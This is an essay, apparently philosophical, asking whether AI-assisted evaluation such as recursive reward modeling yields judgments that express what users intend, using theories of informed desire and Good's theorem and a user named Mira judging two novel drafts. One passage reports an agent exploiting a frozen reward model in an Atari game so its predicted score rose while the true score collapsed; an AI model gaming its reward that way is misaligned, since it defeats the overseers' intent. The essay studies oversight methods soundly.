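# Informed preferences as a standard for AI-assisted user judgment

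## What AI-assisted evaluation assumes about its user

AI-assisted evaluation is a method of training AI systems in which a person judges the output of one system with help from another. Developers rely on human judgment where no automatic test of quality exists. People compare two answers or grade an essay, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind of output they approved. This is harder when the output is too long or too technical for a person to judge alone, such as a contract of several thousand pages or a program that only a specialist can read. A second system can then point out errors, summarize the output, or supply facts that the person lacks.

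A *user* is the person an AI system works for and whose intentions it should serve; in the cases below, the user is also the evaluator. The *assistant* is the system that helps, and an *assisted judgment* is the verdict the user gives after receiving that help. Developers who train on assisted judgments assume that a better-informed verdict is closer to what the user really wants. Philosophers have long worked with a related idea, and many have defined a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed. Both ideas appeal to an *informed preference*, the preference a person would have if they knew the facts and made no mistakes in reasoning. Both therefore rest on claims about people, and better AI systems would not by themselves make those claims true.

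### Reward modeling and its recursive form

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that behave as their users intend. An agent here is a program that acts in an environment and observes what happens. Reinforcement learning trains such a program by giving it a numerical reward for what it does, so that it learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. In a computer game the score can serve as the reward, but answering email or running a business has no score, and users understand their own objectives too loosely to write them down as a formula.

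Reward modeling derives the reward from the user's feedback. The user responds to the agent's behavior, for instance by picking the better of two attempts. A separate system, the reward model, learns from many such judgments to predict how well the user would rate new behavior, and the agent trains on those predictions. The agent and the reward model learn at the same time, so the user can keep correcting the reward model as the agent changes. When experimenters froze the reward model in an Atari game, a new agent learned to exploit the model's mistakes, so the predicted score rose while the true game score collapsed. The user never has to show the agent how to do the task, because the agent works that out from feedback about what to achieve.

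Leike and colleagues base the approach on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They find this plausible because most humans can learn what others intend, and because machine learning has done well with other concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behavior that leads to it. They concede exceptions, such as questions with a yes-or-no answer, but the assumption holds even for these if the user also wants an explanation.

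Some outcomes are too hard for users to evaluate alone. Machine code is too technical for most people, a corporate network is too complicated, and the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem appear too late. Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modeling* for these cases. In step 1, the user trains an agent, A(1), by ordinary reward modeling on a task simple enough to judge without help. In step k, the previous agent, A(k−1), helps the user evaluate what the new agent, A(k), has done. It may supply relevant information, summarize large amounts of data, interpret A(k)'s internals, or solve a sub-problem the user gives it. The user's feedback trains a reward model, which is used to train A(k), and A(k) can then help with A(k+1). In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) argued that this should work because help makes the user's evaluation easier,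 and the assistant's job is easier than the original task, so the assistant is easier to evaluate too.

One worked example in the 2018 paper is a fantasy novel. To reward an agent for writing a good one, the user would have to read and assess every attempt in full. An assistant could extract the plot, check spelling and grammar, summarize character development, and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks covers one aspect of the book and requires writing far less text than a novel, and most educated people could do them. The user then combines the results into an overall judgment.

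Leike and colleagues point to two ways this can go wrong. The evaluation must be divided into parts that together cover everything, because the new agent may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. The mistakes of A(k−1) might also lead to larger mistakes in A(k), and they consider it an important open question whether this happens. If developers could bound the errors, one could argue that the whole chain is aligned, using reasoning similar to mathematical induction. At each step, the user does a smaller share of the work and automated systems fill in more of the details.

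The method also assumes that help lets users work out more without changing what they count as good. Leike and colleagues draw an analogy with formal logic to show how wide a range of problems the recursion could cover. Ordinary reward modeling resembles a formula of the form ∃x φ(x), "there is an x such that φ holds of x". The agent proposes a behavior x, and the user's evaluation φ decides whether it is good. One level up, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where one agent proposes x, the assistant responds with y, and the user evaluates x in the light of y. The analogy treats φ as the same formula throughout. That is clearly right for their example of a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, since anyone can check a proposed route and the conditions for a correct one never change. It is much less clear whether a person's taste in novels stays fixed in the same way.

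Alignment researchers have kept recursive reward modeling among their methods. In the blog post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike writes that he became more confident in it after AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they would have found unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, lists it alongside *debate*, in which two copies of an AI system try to expose flaws in each other's output before a human judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of AI help make human fact-checkers more accurate and which make them rely on the AI too much.

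### What an AI system could be aligned with

Leike and colleagues set aside what they call the preference payload, which covers whose preferences an agent should serve, how to trade off different users' preferences, and when an agent should disobey. They consider one agent and one user, and they claim that their approach is neutral between ethical outlooks as long as users can provide enough feedback. This is a reasonable limit for a technical paper. It excludes disagreement between people, but one person may still judge differently before and after receiving help. A developer who trains on assisted judgments has already chosen the later judgment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the more general problem that, if preferences have several layers and change through interaction, it is unclear which layer should count as authoritative.

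Some of the trouble comes from treating preference, intention and wellbeing as synonyms. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. An *intention* is a commitment to an end or a plan. *Wellbeing* is what is good for a person, whatever they prefer or intend. For example, a runner with a damaged knee might intend to run a race in May but, at six in the morning, prefer staying in bed to training, when she would be best off giving up running for a year. A system that controls her alarm clock should leave her asleep if it serves her preference, wake her if it serves her intention, and cancel her race entry if it serves her wellbeing.

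Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six possible targets. An AI system could do:

1. what the user instructs it to do;
2. what the user intends it to do (expressed intentions);
3. what the user's behavior reveals that the user prefers (revealed preferences);
4. what the user would want if rational and informed (informed preferences);
5. what is in the user's interest, or best for the user objectively speaking (wellbeing);
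6. what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it (values).

Gabriel finds fault with each target in turn. An AI that follows instructions may take them too literally, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Aiming at the user's intentions avoids this, and Gabriel cites Leike and colleagues as treating intentions as the target. But an intention can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. It may also give too little guidance to a system that acts at great speed, because on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, which Gabriel cites, intentions belong to larger plans that people leave partly blank and fill in later. Data on revealed preferences are plentiful, but many different objectives fit the same behavior. Revealed preferences also include choices that harm the chooser, wishes about how other people should live, and the reduced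 expectations of people who have adapted to deprivation.

According to Gabriel, informed preferences screen out many errors that come from limited information and poor reasoning, and they may be closer to what a person really wants. He objects, however, that nobody can observe what a person would want if informed, so a developer has to apply some corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, and the approach is then no longer strictly empirical. He also doubts that informed preferences exclude harmful goals. On David Hume's view of reason, a person with full information and flawless means-end reasoning could still have any goal, including hurting themselves or others, so an AI system would still need further limits. One could reply that reason also rules out worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass while neglecting health and friendships. Gabriel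 considers that richer conception of rationality too contested, and too vague about which goals it requires, to serve as a target.

For someone judging a novel, the filter matters more than Hume's point. Defenders of AI-assisted evaluation have a partial answer to the problem of the filter. Their method informs the user and then asks what they prefer, so it records an actual preference rather than a guess at what they would prefer if informed. But the user receives only a few remarks, not full information, and somebody or something has to choose them, so the filter has moved from the developer's calculations to the assistant's choice of what to mention.

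Gabriel goes on from informed preferences to consider wellbeing. It appeals to him because people broadly agree on its core elements, such as health, security and social relationships, but he objects that something can be in my interest without my being entitled to it, as stealing sometimes is. He ends with values, and with the further problem of who should choose them. He also treats intentions and informed preferences as separate targets, which matters for assisted judgment. He counts being misinformed among the faults an intention can have, and so as a reason to limit the authority of intentions. A developer who corrects the user's information and then claims to have served the user's intention has switched targets and needs to justify the switch. People do appear to make similar distinctions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advisors, found that people would not always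 use an advisor for tasks that gave it more autonomy, even when both its decision and its reasons matched their measured values.

### The assumption as an argument

None of these works spells out why an assisted judgment should express a user's intention better than an unaided one. The reconstruction below breaks the assumption into five premises.

1. The target is what the user intends.
2. True information and better reasoning move the user's verdict towards the verdict that the user would give if fully informed.
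3. There is one such fully informed verdict.
4. That verdict has authority over the user's present verdict where the two differ.
5. The fully informed verdict expresses what the user intends.

Therefore assisted judgment expresses what the user intends better than unaided judgment does.

The first premise is the problem that Leike and colleagues set out to solve. The texts support the other premises to varying degrees. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the goal of AI-assisted oversight as feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit. It also treats some actual judgments as errors by this standard. Raters may favor longer answers merely because they are longer, and people would not, on deeper reflection, endorse every judgment that such biases produce.

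*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) comes closest to asserting that a single, authoritative informed verdict exists. It lists reasons why people answer questions about their values badly, including bias, missing expertise and limited capacity to think a problem through, but holds that the idea of a right answer still makes sense in such cases. One could then define alignment in terms of the answer a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time, and help in avoiding bias, a condition the paper calls *reflective equilibrium*. But the paper also doubts that this concept is well defined for actual humans. Following the economist Robert Sugden, it denies that a person consists of a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone shell, so removing the errors may not reveal a set of answers.

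The premise that the informed verdict expresses the user's intention gets the least discussion, perhaps because the usual examples make it look obvious. In an example from the Google DeepMind plan, one AI system drafts very long legal contracts and a second finds flaws in them. A human reads the few lines in question and decides whether they are a flaw relative to the original intent for the contract. If the clients wanted to be free to leave after a year, and a clause on page 900 binds them for five, they will recognize the mistake as soon as they see it. They had this aim before anyone drafted the clause, and the help only shows them that the draft defeats it. Much of what developers want from assistance is similar. A program meant to sort a list either sorts it or does not, and for such work all five premises are close to trivial.

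A developer might answer that the argument asks for more than the method needs, since Leike and colleagues want a practical technique whose results people can trust more than those of current systems, not an ultimate verdict. But calling one verdict better than another still requires a standard for judging both. Researchers can use the correct answer for a factual question and the clients' stated purpose for the contract. A novel has no correct answer, and if the user never settled on anything more definite than "a good one", the fully informed verdict seems to be the only standard left, so even the comparative conclusion depends heavily on the argument's premises.

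### Mira's two drafts

Suppose a user named Mira is training a system to write fantasy novels. She reads two drafts and prefers draft A to draft B. Her assistant then tells her four true things about A: that it contradicts itself between chapters, that its plot resembles that of a book she has not read, how a bereaved reader would feel at its ending, and that critics find its style dated. Mira thinks this over and now prefers B.

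One can say that she wanted B all along, because she wanted a good novel and had misjudged A as the better of the two, much as the clients misjudged their contract until someone showed them the clause. One can also say that she wanted A, for the reasons she had while reading it, and that the conversation gave her a new want. Or perhaps she had no settled preference about originality, or about the feelings of bereaved readers, until the assistant raised them, in which case she had no earlier preference to be right or wrong about.

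The four remarks may not call for the same answer. She overlooked the contradiction, which was in the text she was judging. The other book is outside that text, and its existence counts against A only if she cares whether her novel is original. To weigh the remark about the bereaved reader, she has to take up someone else's point of view. The critics have already reached a verdict, by standards that may or may not be hers.

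Training is the same whichever account is true. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that a comparison between two outputs conveys at most about one bit of information, however much thought went into it. The reward model receives only Mira's verdict, "B over A", and not which remark changed her mind, and the next system learns to write books more like B.

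## Defining a person's good by what they would want if informed

Philosophers of wellbeing discuss cases like Mira's, in which a person wants one thing, learns more, and then wants another. These cases challenge the *desire-fulfillment theory*, which says that what is good for people is getting what they want. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) traces the theory's rise among economists. Early in the twentieth century, A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness and proposed measuring them indirectly, through people's desires and the money those desires lead them to spend. Later economists stopped referring to states of mind and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. One of them, John Harsanyi, wrote that in deciding what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

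Much of the theory's appeal comes from the thought that nobody can benefit a person by giving them things that don't attract them at all. The philosopher Peter Railton made this thought into a requirement: whatever is good in itself for a person must have some connection with what they would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Philosophers call this requirement internalism about wellbeing. By including the condition about awareness, Railton concedes that what people find attractive while unaware may be a poor guide to their good.

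### Where actual desires go wrong

A thirsty man wants to drink a glass of clear liquid that he thinks is water but is actually bleach. If getting what he wants is good for him, then drinking the bleach is good for him. A desire theorist can answer that he wants the drink only to quench his thirst, and that only desires for things wanted for their own sake should count. Most desire theorists accept this restriction anyway. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only for a skiing trip, so the snow does her no good once she has canceled the trip.

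The restriction does not resolve every case in which people want what is bad for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. She may well want the marriage for its own sake. People can also fail to want what is good for them. Sobel imagines that he would love the taste of pineapple, and so would benefit from eating some, but has never tried it and has no desire to.

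Heathwood thinks that the theory can handle such cases without amendment. Suppose someone longs for a slice of cherry pie, for its own sake, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. Heathwood replies that eating the pie is good in itself for them but bad for them all things considered, because the illness will frustrate many of their other desires, such as the desire to go on a hike. The same reply works for the bleach and the marriage. It works less well for the pineapple, where there is no present desire to satisfy, though a defender could point to the desire for more that the first bite would produce.

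Most philosophers in this tradition change which desires count. On a *full-information account*, as Sobel describes it, we start with the person as she is and suppose she were better informed about the world and about what each of her options would be like. The preferences she would then have determine what is good for her now. The model is John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century test of competent judges. By that test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option does more for their wellbeing.

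### Four definitions

Henry Sidgwick may have been the first to treat the idea in detail, in *The Methods of Ethics*. He suggested identifying a person's good with what they would desire, "supposing the desirer to possess a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what attaining it would be like. He then extended the test to a person's good on the whole, which is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of every course of conduct open to them. Heathwood notes that Sidgwick did not ultimately adopt the view.

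John Rawls applied this idea to whole lives in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, a person's good depends on the most rational long-term plan of life for them, which is the plan they would choose after careful reflection. They would review all the relevant facts, consider "what it would be like to carry out these plans", and work out which course of action would best realize their more fundamental desires.

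In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a person's desire rational if it would survive or result from a process of confronting their desires with information. He named this process cognitive psychotherapy.

In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi separated a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behavior, from their true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew every relevant fact, never reasoned less carefully than they could, and were in a frame of mind that favored choosing rationally. With this distinction, Harsanyi could make a person's own preferences the ultimate criterion of their good and still say that the man with the bleach is making a mistake.

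These definitions resemble each other enough for philosophers to discuss them together, but they do not idealize the same things.

| | Facts | Foresight | Vividness | Logic | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | facts about outcomes | perfect | yes, emotional as well as intellectual | no explicit condition | no explicit condition |
| Rawls | all relevant facts | of what living each plan would be like | partly, through the same condition | careful reflection | no explicit condition |
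| Brandt | relevant facts now available | only as far as those facts allow | yes, with repetition | yes | no, and no induced relaxation |
| Harsanyi | all relevant facts | only as part of the facts | no explicit condition | the greatest possible care | yes |

The differences change the results in ordinary cases. A smoker may be able to recite the risk of lung disease without ever having pictured a year of struggling for breath. He meets Harsanyi's condition about facts but lacks the emotional forecast that Sidgwick requires and the vivid representation that Brandt requires. An employee who has just read an insulting email may foresee exactly what resigning would lead to and still want to resign because she is furious. Harsanyi can discount her wish because she is angry, but Sidgwick can discount it only if a perfect emotional forecast would calm her down. If a drug has a side effect that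 no one has discovered, a patient's desire to take it may pass Brandt's test, which uses only available information, but fail Sidgwick's.

Brandt and Harsanyi disagree most sharply about the role of calm. For Harsanyi, a true preference requires, among other things, a suitable state of mind. Brandt forbids artificially induced relaxation because he suspects it changes desires by some means other than the facts.

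### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns that the name is misleading. Brandt studied methods that therapists used and kept only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic.

1. Take a desire, or an aversion, that the person has for its own sake. To check that it is of this kind, see whether it would persist if they put all thought of its likely consequences out of mind.
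2. Collect the available information that is relevant to it.
3. Have the person bring this information to mind repeatedly, "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time".
4. Keep out every other influence. Brandt lists the prestige of another person, evaluative language, rewards and punishments from outside, and induced feelings such as relaxation.
5. Observe the result. If the desire disappears, it was irrational. If it survives, it is rational.

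The exclusions matter as much as the information. On Sennett's reading, Brandt thinks each excluded influence could introduce somebody's values, and he wants only facts and logic to change a desire.

Brandt expected facts to have this effect because he thought people acquire many desires by association and can lose them in similar ways. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes three ways of losing them. A person can come to associate the desired thing with something unpleasant, or the pleasant association can lapse until the attraction fades. The third way, discrimination, matters most to Brandt's argument. In discrimination, the person reminds themselves how the thing they like or dislike differs from similar things. Brandt also described four common sources of mistaken desires: false beliefs, attitudes adopted from advertising or culture without experience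 of the thing itself, generalization from atypical examples, and severe deprivation early in life.

A woman wants to avoid all dogs because one bit her when she was a child. Her aversion is based on an atypical example. She repeatedly and vividly reminds herself that few dogs bite, that the one that bit her was guarding its food, and that the spaniel next door has lived peacefully among children for years. If she learns to tell the spaniel apart from the dog she remembers, and her aversion to dogs in general fades, Brandt would call that aversion irrational.

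A compulsive eater might go through the same process and crave food as strongly as before, even though he knows what his eating is doing to his heart and pictures the operation and its effect on his family. Brandt accepted that some desires resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that "by my definition these qualify as rational". Sennett regards this as a serious mistake, since the compulsive eater seems clearly irrational. He suggests calling a desire rational if facts strengthen or create it, irrational if they remove it, and neither if they leave it unchanged.

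Piper doubts the predictions themselves. Someone who longs for wealth because of a poor childhood might think hard about that childhood and want wealth even more, as a reason to congratulate themselves. Brandt answered such worries by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. Piper objects that this standard is no more secure, because claims about what reflection *would* do still rest on what is conceivable rather than on what has happened.

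Sennett's objection is more fundamental than the difficulty of prediction. Brandt's test measures how a person's desires respond to facts, but it doesn't assess whether they ought to respond that way. Suppose a remark about hygiene in restaurant kitchens permanently spoils someone's pleasure in eating out. The pleasure fails the test, but it is far from obvious that the remark gave them a good reason to stop enjoying restaurants. The same problem arises whenever someone treats a change of mind after new information as proof that the information justified the change.

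### Why a fully informed self is a poor model

Let A be an actual person and A+ the same person after the idealizations. A simple full-information account then has this form:

> x is good for A ⟺ A+ wants x for A+.

Suppose that A wants to see a film this evening and does not know when it starts. Looking up the time would be good for A. But A+ already knows when every film starts and does not want to look anything up, so on this schema looking up the time does A no good. Limiting the schema to things people want for their own sake would exclude this case, since A wants the listing only as a means of seeing the film, but it would not exclude the pleasure of finding things out. Learning a language and reading a detective story for the first time are good in themselves for many people, yet A+ has no reason to want either, because A+ already knows the language and how the story ends.

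The mistake is an instance of what Shope (1978) called the *conditional fallacy*. A philosopher commits it by proposing that some claim p is true just in case b would happen if a happened, while overlooking that a's happening may change whether p is true. In the film example, p is the claim that looking up the time would be good for A, and a is A's becoming fully informed. Full information removes the ignorance that made looking up the time worthwhile. In another paper from the same year, *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, Shope argued that Rawls's and Brandt's definitions fail mainly because they rely on conditionals of this kind. He concluded that nobody could yet define a rational desire.

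A+ may also want things that are no use to A. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, accepts that he might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but says "you would do me no favour by giving me caviar now", because his palate would need training first. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. The informed self's wish to spend the evening on a hard problem has little bearing on how the laborer should spend his. The desire theory was attractive because it connected a person's good to what appeals to that person, and neither the caviar nor the theorem appeals to the actual person.

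### The advisor's repair

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, keeps the informed self and changes what it wants things for. He gives A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full knowledge of A's body, psychology, circumstances and history and of the laws that govern them. A+ also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. The philosopher then asks A+ "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were to find himself in A's actual condition:

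> x is good for A ⟺ A+ wants A to want x, in A's actual condition and circumstances.

This is an *ideal-advisor account*. In Railton's example, a traveler called Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a familiar drink, a tall glass of milk. He does not realize that he is dehydrated, which travelers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen his dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and that recovering would help with the homesickness. Although he knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want them, or at least to act as if he did.

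A dehydrated Lonnie who merely learned the facts would probably choose clear fluids for himself, so the choice of drink does not by itself separate the two schemas. They would differ over a leaflet about dehydration, which Lonnie-Plus has no use for but can want Lonnie to read. In the same way, A+ can want A to look up the film times, leave the caviar alone, and read the detective story without knowing the ending.

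Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus wishes them for him. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would give that advice. Railton also uses them to explain what happens to people. Another traveler, Tad, is in the same condition but happens to want clear fluids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants fit his interests better, whether through knowledge or luck. Sobel, by contrast, reserves "subjective" for accounts on which the right sort of desire grounds a person's good and does not merely track it. That contrast lies behind the later dispute over why anyone should idealize desires at all.

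Michael Smith gave a parallel account of reasons for action. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, sets out the two options that Smith compared. On the *example model*, people have reason to do what they would be motivated to do if they were rational. On the *advice model*, which Smith preferred, they have reason to do what their rational selves would advise them to do:

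> A has reason to do y in circumstances C ⟺ A+ would advise A to do y in C.

Smith's best-known illustration, which he adapted from Gary Watson, is about calm rather than information. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A fully rational version of him would feel no anger and would walk over to shake hands. If the actual player walked over, he might well lose control and hit his opponent. The sensible advice is to leave the court, though the rational version would not need to.

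Johnson argues that the repair was unnecessary because the example model can accommodate Smith's criticisms quite easily. He also doubts that it succeeds, because the more an account has to do with advice, the less it preserves the link between a person's reasons and their own motivation. Tubert replies in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that the link survives because the advice depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology.

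The informed self also might not wish the actual self well. An informed Griffin might find the actual Griffin's ignorance of caviar so pathetic that he thinks, in Heathwood's words, "then shoot me". Stipulating that the advisor cares only about the advised person's wellbeing would make the account circular, because it would explain what is good for a person by what someone who wants what is good for that person would want. Shemmer shows that the problem extends beyond spiteful advisors. The informed self has different tastes and goals, so it has to adjust its wishes to suit the actual self, but the advisor account gives no rule for doing so. If the informed self has come to love expensive wine, it could leave out of its advice anything the actual self wouldn't enjoy enough to justify the price, but that rule relies on the notions of pleasure and wellbeing that the account was meant to explain.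 Shemmer also imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require, and then wants the actual self to convert too. He proposes that advice should count only if the actual person could in principle reasonably accept it, perhaps because someone they have reason to trust can see its justification.

The conditional fallacy can also return if the actual person has to meet the advisor. Hyun's *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* describes a Mrs. Prideful who, on meeting her advisor, would realize that the advisor was far more rational than she was and would then lose all her ordinary motivations, including the motivation to eat when hungry. She has a reason to eat, but her motivations after the meeting would not reflect it. Railton's schema escapes this objection because A never talks to A+, but a person who takes advice from an AI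 system does have to talk to it.

### Whose good an informed desire concerns

An informed and benevolent person wants many things that have little to do with their own wellbeing. In a well-known example from Derek Parfit, someone meets a stranger who appears to have a fatal disease, feels sympathy, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but the sympathizer never hears of it. More information would not have removed the sympathizer's desire, yet its fulfillment does not seem to make the sympathizer's life go better.

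An account that defines a person's good by their informed desires has to specify which desires it means. This is the *problem of scope*. In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel (1998) asks whether his readers would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or receive an important boost to their careers. Many would choose the forest, but it would be odd to infer that saving it does more for their wellbeing than the career boost would. Rich people who vote for higher taxes on the rich also seem to prefer something other than what is best for themselves.

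Sobel calls an account *inclusive* if every informed preference counts towards a person's wellbeing and *exclusive* if only some do. An inclusive account makes informed self-sacrifice impossible. If a woman knowingly gives up her career to look after a sick friend, and this is what she most wants all things considered, by definition she has done what is best for herself and has sacrificed nothing. An exclusive account allows for self-sacrifice but needs a principle for deciding which preferences to exclude. Excluding moral preferences is not enough, because people also care about their teams and countries in ways that do not seem to be about their own good. Sobel finds the existing proposals inadequate.

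The move to an advisor does not solve the problem, because A+ may sincerely want A to give up the promotion for the forest. One could require A+ to want things only for A's own sake, but that phrase relies on the idea of A's good, which makes the definition circular, the same problem that threatened the benevolent advisor. Sobel would let the informed person decide which of her concerns should carry weight in what a moral theory promotes on her behalf, whether or not they serve her wellbeing.

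In AI-assisted evaluation, the problem of scope does not stop a developer from serving users' intentions, because those intentions need not be self-interested. If Mira turns against draft A because its ending would hurt a bereaved reader, she is caring about someone else, and a system that follows her verdict may still serve her intentions well. But the developer cannot then claim that draft B is better *for Mira* just because she prefers it when informed.

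### Where the assisted evaluator stands

Mira begins as A, and four remarks bring her a little closer to A+. The developer then asks her which draft is better. If she answers with her own new preference, her verdict fits the simple full-information schema, and the informed Mira serves as an example for the uninformed one. If she answers according to which draft would suit the uninformed Mira who sat down to read that morning, she acts as her earlier self's advisor.

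The choice between the schemas makes no difference for the legal contract in the Google DeepMind plan. A clause that binds the clients for five years binds them whether or not they have noticed it, so the informed client and the advisor to the uninformed client give the same answer. A novel is different, because part of its value depends on what the reader does not know. Suppose draft A depends on a surprise ending, and the assistant's plot summary gives it away. The informed Mira finds A flat and prefers B. An advisor who remembered not knowing the ending might still choose A for her, just as people recommend films to friends without giving away the ending. If the developer records only Mira's own preference, the next system learns to write fewer surprises. This is the same problem as in the film times example, but in a form that could occur in training.

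The schemas can also give different results for the contradiction between chapters. Now that Mira knows about it, she winces each time she reaches it. As an advisor, she would have to decide whether a flaw she would never have noticed makes the book worse for her to read. She might say that it does, because she wants a well-made book and not merely the impression of one, or that it hardly matters in a book she reads for fun. The advisor schema doesn't settle this question, which illustrates Shemmer's complaint that it lacks a rule for adjusting advice.

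A developer could ask for the advisor's verdict directly by telling evaluators to choose the draft they would want to receive if they had not seen the assistant's notes. Mira is in some ways well placed to answer, since she was that reader an hour ago. *Good advice and rational action* (2000) objects to Smith's model because people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise and take advice only from other people. In assisted evaluation, the help also comes from outside, from the assistant, and Mira then speaks for her earlier self. Brandt would have excluded the critics' view that A's style is dated, because it comes with their prestige and contains an evaluative word, but he could have allowed the contradiction as a plain fact about the text.

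Railton recognized that giving a person the information needed to discover their informed interests may change their psychology, and so disturb what the procedure is meant to measure. A+ may also be unable to set his own present desires aside when he considers what to want for A. Railton noted that even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to alter what they report, and he called for a "perturbation theory" to account for this. Mira's verdict raises this problem as well as the problem of partial information, since she has heard four remarks and A+ knows everything. Railton tentatively suggested a way to get from small changes to complete ones. People often know how one new fact would change a desire, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him, and a long series of such changes might lead all the way to A+. He added that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't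 affect the result, which he called "a big 'if'".

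## Whether more information brings a judgment closer to the informed one

Railton's "big 'if'" concerned a series of changes that ends in full information. AI-assisted evaluation stops much earlier, after a few remarks from the assistant, so its developers need a stronger claim to be true, that true remarks at least usually bring the user's verdict closer to the one she would give if she knew everything. The best support for this claim comes from decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational person who can look at free evidence before choosing never expects to do worse by looking.

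### Good's theorem

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of Good's argument in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. The philosopher Frank Ramsey also proved the result before Good, in a note that stayed unpublished for decades and appeared as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. The preamble printed with the note compares collecting evidence to gambling, except that this gamble is always worth taking when the evidence is free.

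The theorem is about *expected utility*, which is the average value of the possible outcomes to a person, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. Suppose Mira has read her two drafts quickly and is unsure about both. Draft A is worth 8 to her if its chapters are consistent and 4 if they contradict each other, and she thinks these are equally likely. Draft B is worth 8 if its second storyline reaches an ending and 2 if it simply stops, and she thinks these are also equally likely, whatever is true of A. The expected utility of A is 6 and that of B is 5, so without help she picks A.

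The assistant now offers to check A for contradictions, and the check itself would not reduce her utility. Half the time it will find none, and she will keep A, which is then worth 8. Half the time it will find one, which lowers A to 4, and she will switch to B, which has an expected utility of 5. Her expected utility is therefore 6.5 if she accepts the offer and 6 if she declines.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let a* be the option that she would choose without help, and let e be any result the check might have. Whatever the result, a* is still available, so the best option she has after e is worth at least as much as a* is worth after e:

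> max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a* | e), where the maximum is over all her options a.

Now multiply both sides by the probability of e and add up over all possible results. The right-hand side becomes EU(a*), because the value of a* averaged over everything she might learn is just its value before she learns anything. So:

> Σ P(e) · max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a*).

The left side is strictly greater if some possible result would lead her to a better option. If no result could change her mind, as when B is worth at most 3 whatever happens, the check leaves her no better or worse off.

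Good's version assumes that Mira learns the result for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the proof to evidence that only makes something more or less likely. Suppose the assistant's check is unreliable and leaves her 80% sure of a contradiction half the time and 80% sure that there is none the other half. In the first case A is worth 4.8, so she takes B, which is worth 5. In the second A is worth 7.2, so she keeps it. Her average is 6.1, which is still better than the 6 she would expect without the check.

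### The conditions of the proof

The proof works only if Mira's utilities stay fixed, because it compares 6.5 with 6 on a single scale. News of a contradiction meets this condition, since it changes only what she believes about draft A. The critics' opinion may not meet it, because it could teach her to dislike a style she used to enjoy, which would make draft A itself worth less to her. The switch to B would then be a loss by her old tastes and a gain by her new ones, and the theorem provides no third scale for comparing the two.

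She also has to update her beliefs correctly. In the standard version this means *conditionalization*, which requires that when she learns e, her new confidence in any claim equals her earlier confidence in that claim on the supposition that e was true. The theorem doesn't apply to a reader who finds one contradiction and concludes that the whole book must be careless, if she would not have concluded this from merely supposing that the contradiction was there.

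Mira's calculation uses her probabilities for what the assistant will report, and these are only as good as her understanding of how it decides what to report. If she wrongly takes its remarks to be the results of a routine check, the guarantee no longer holds.

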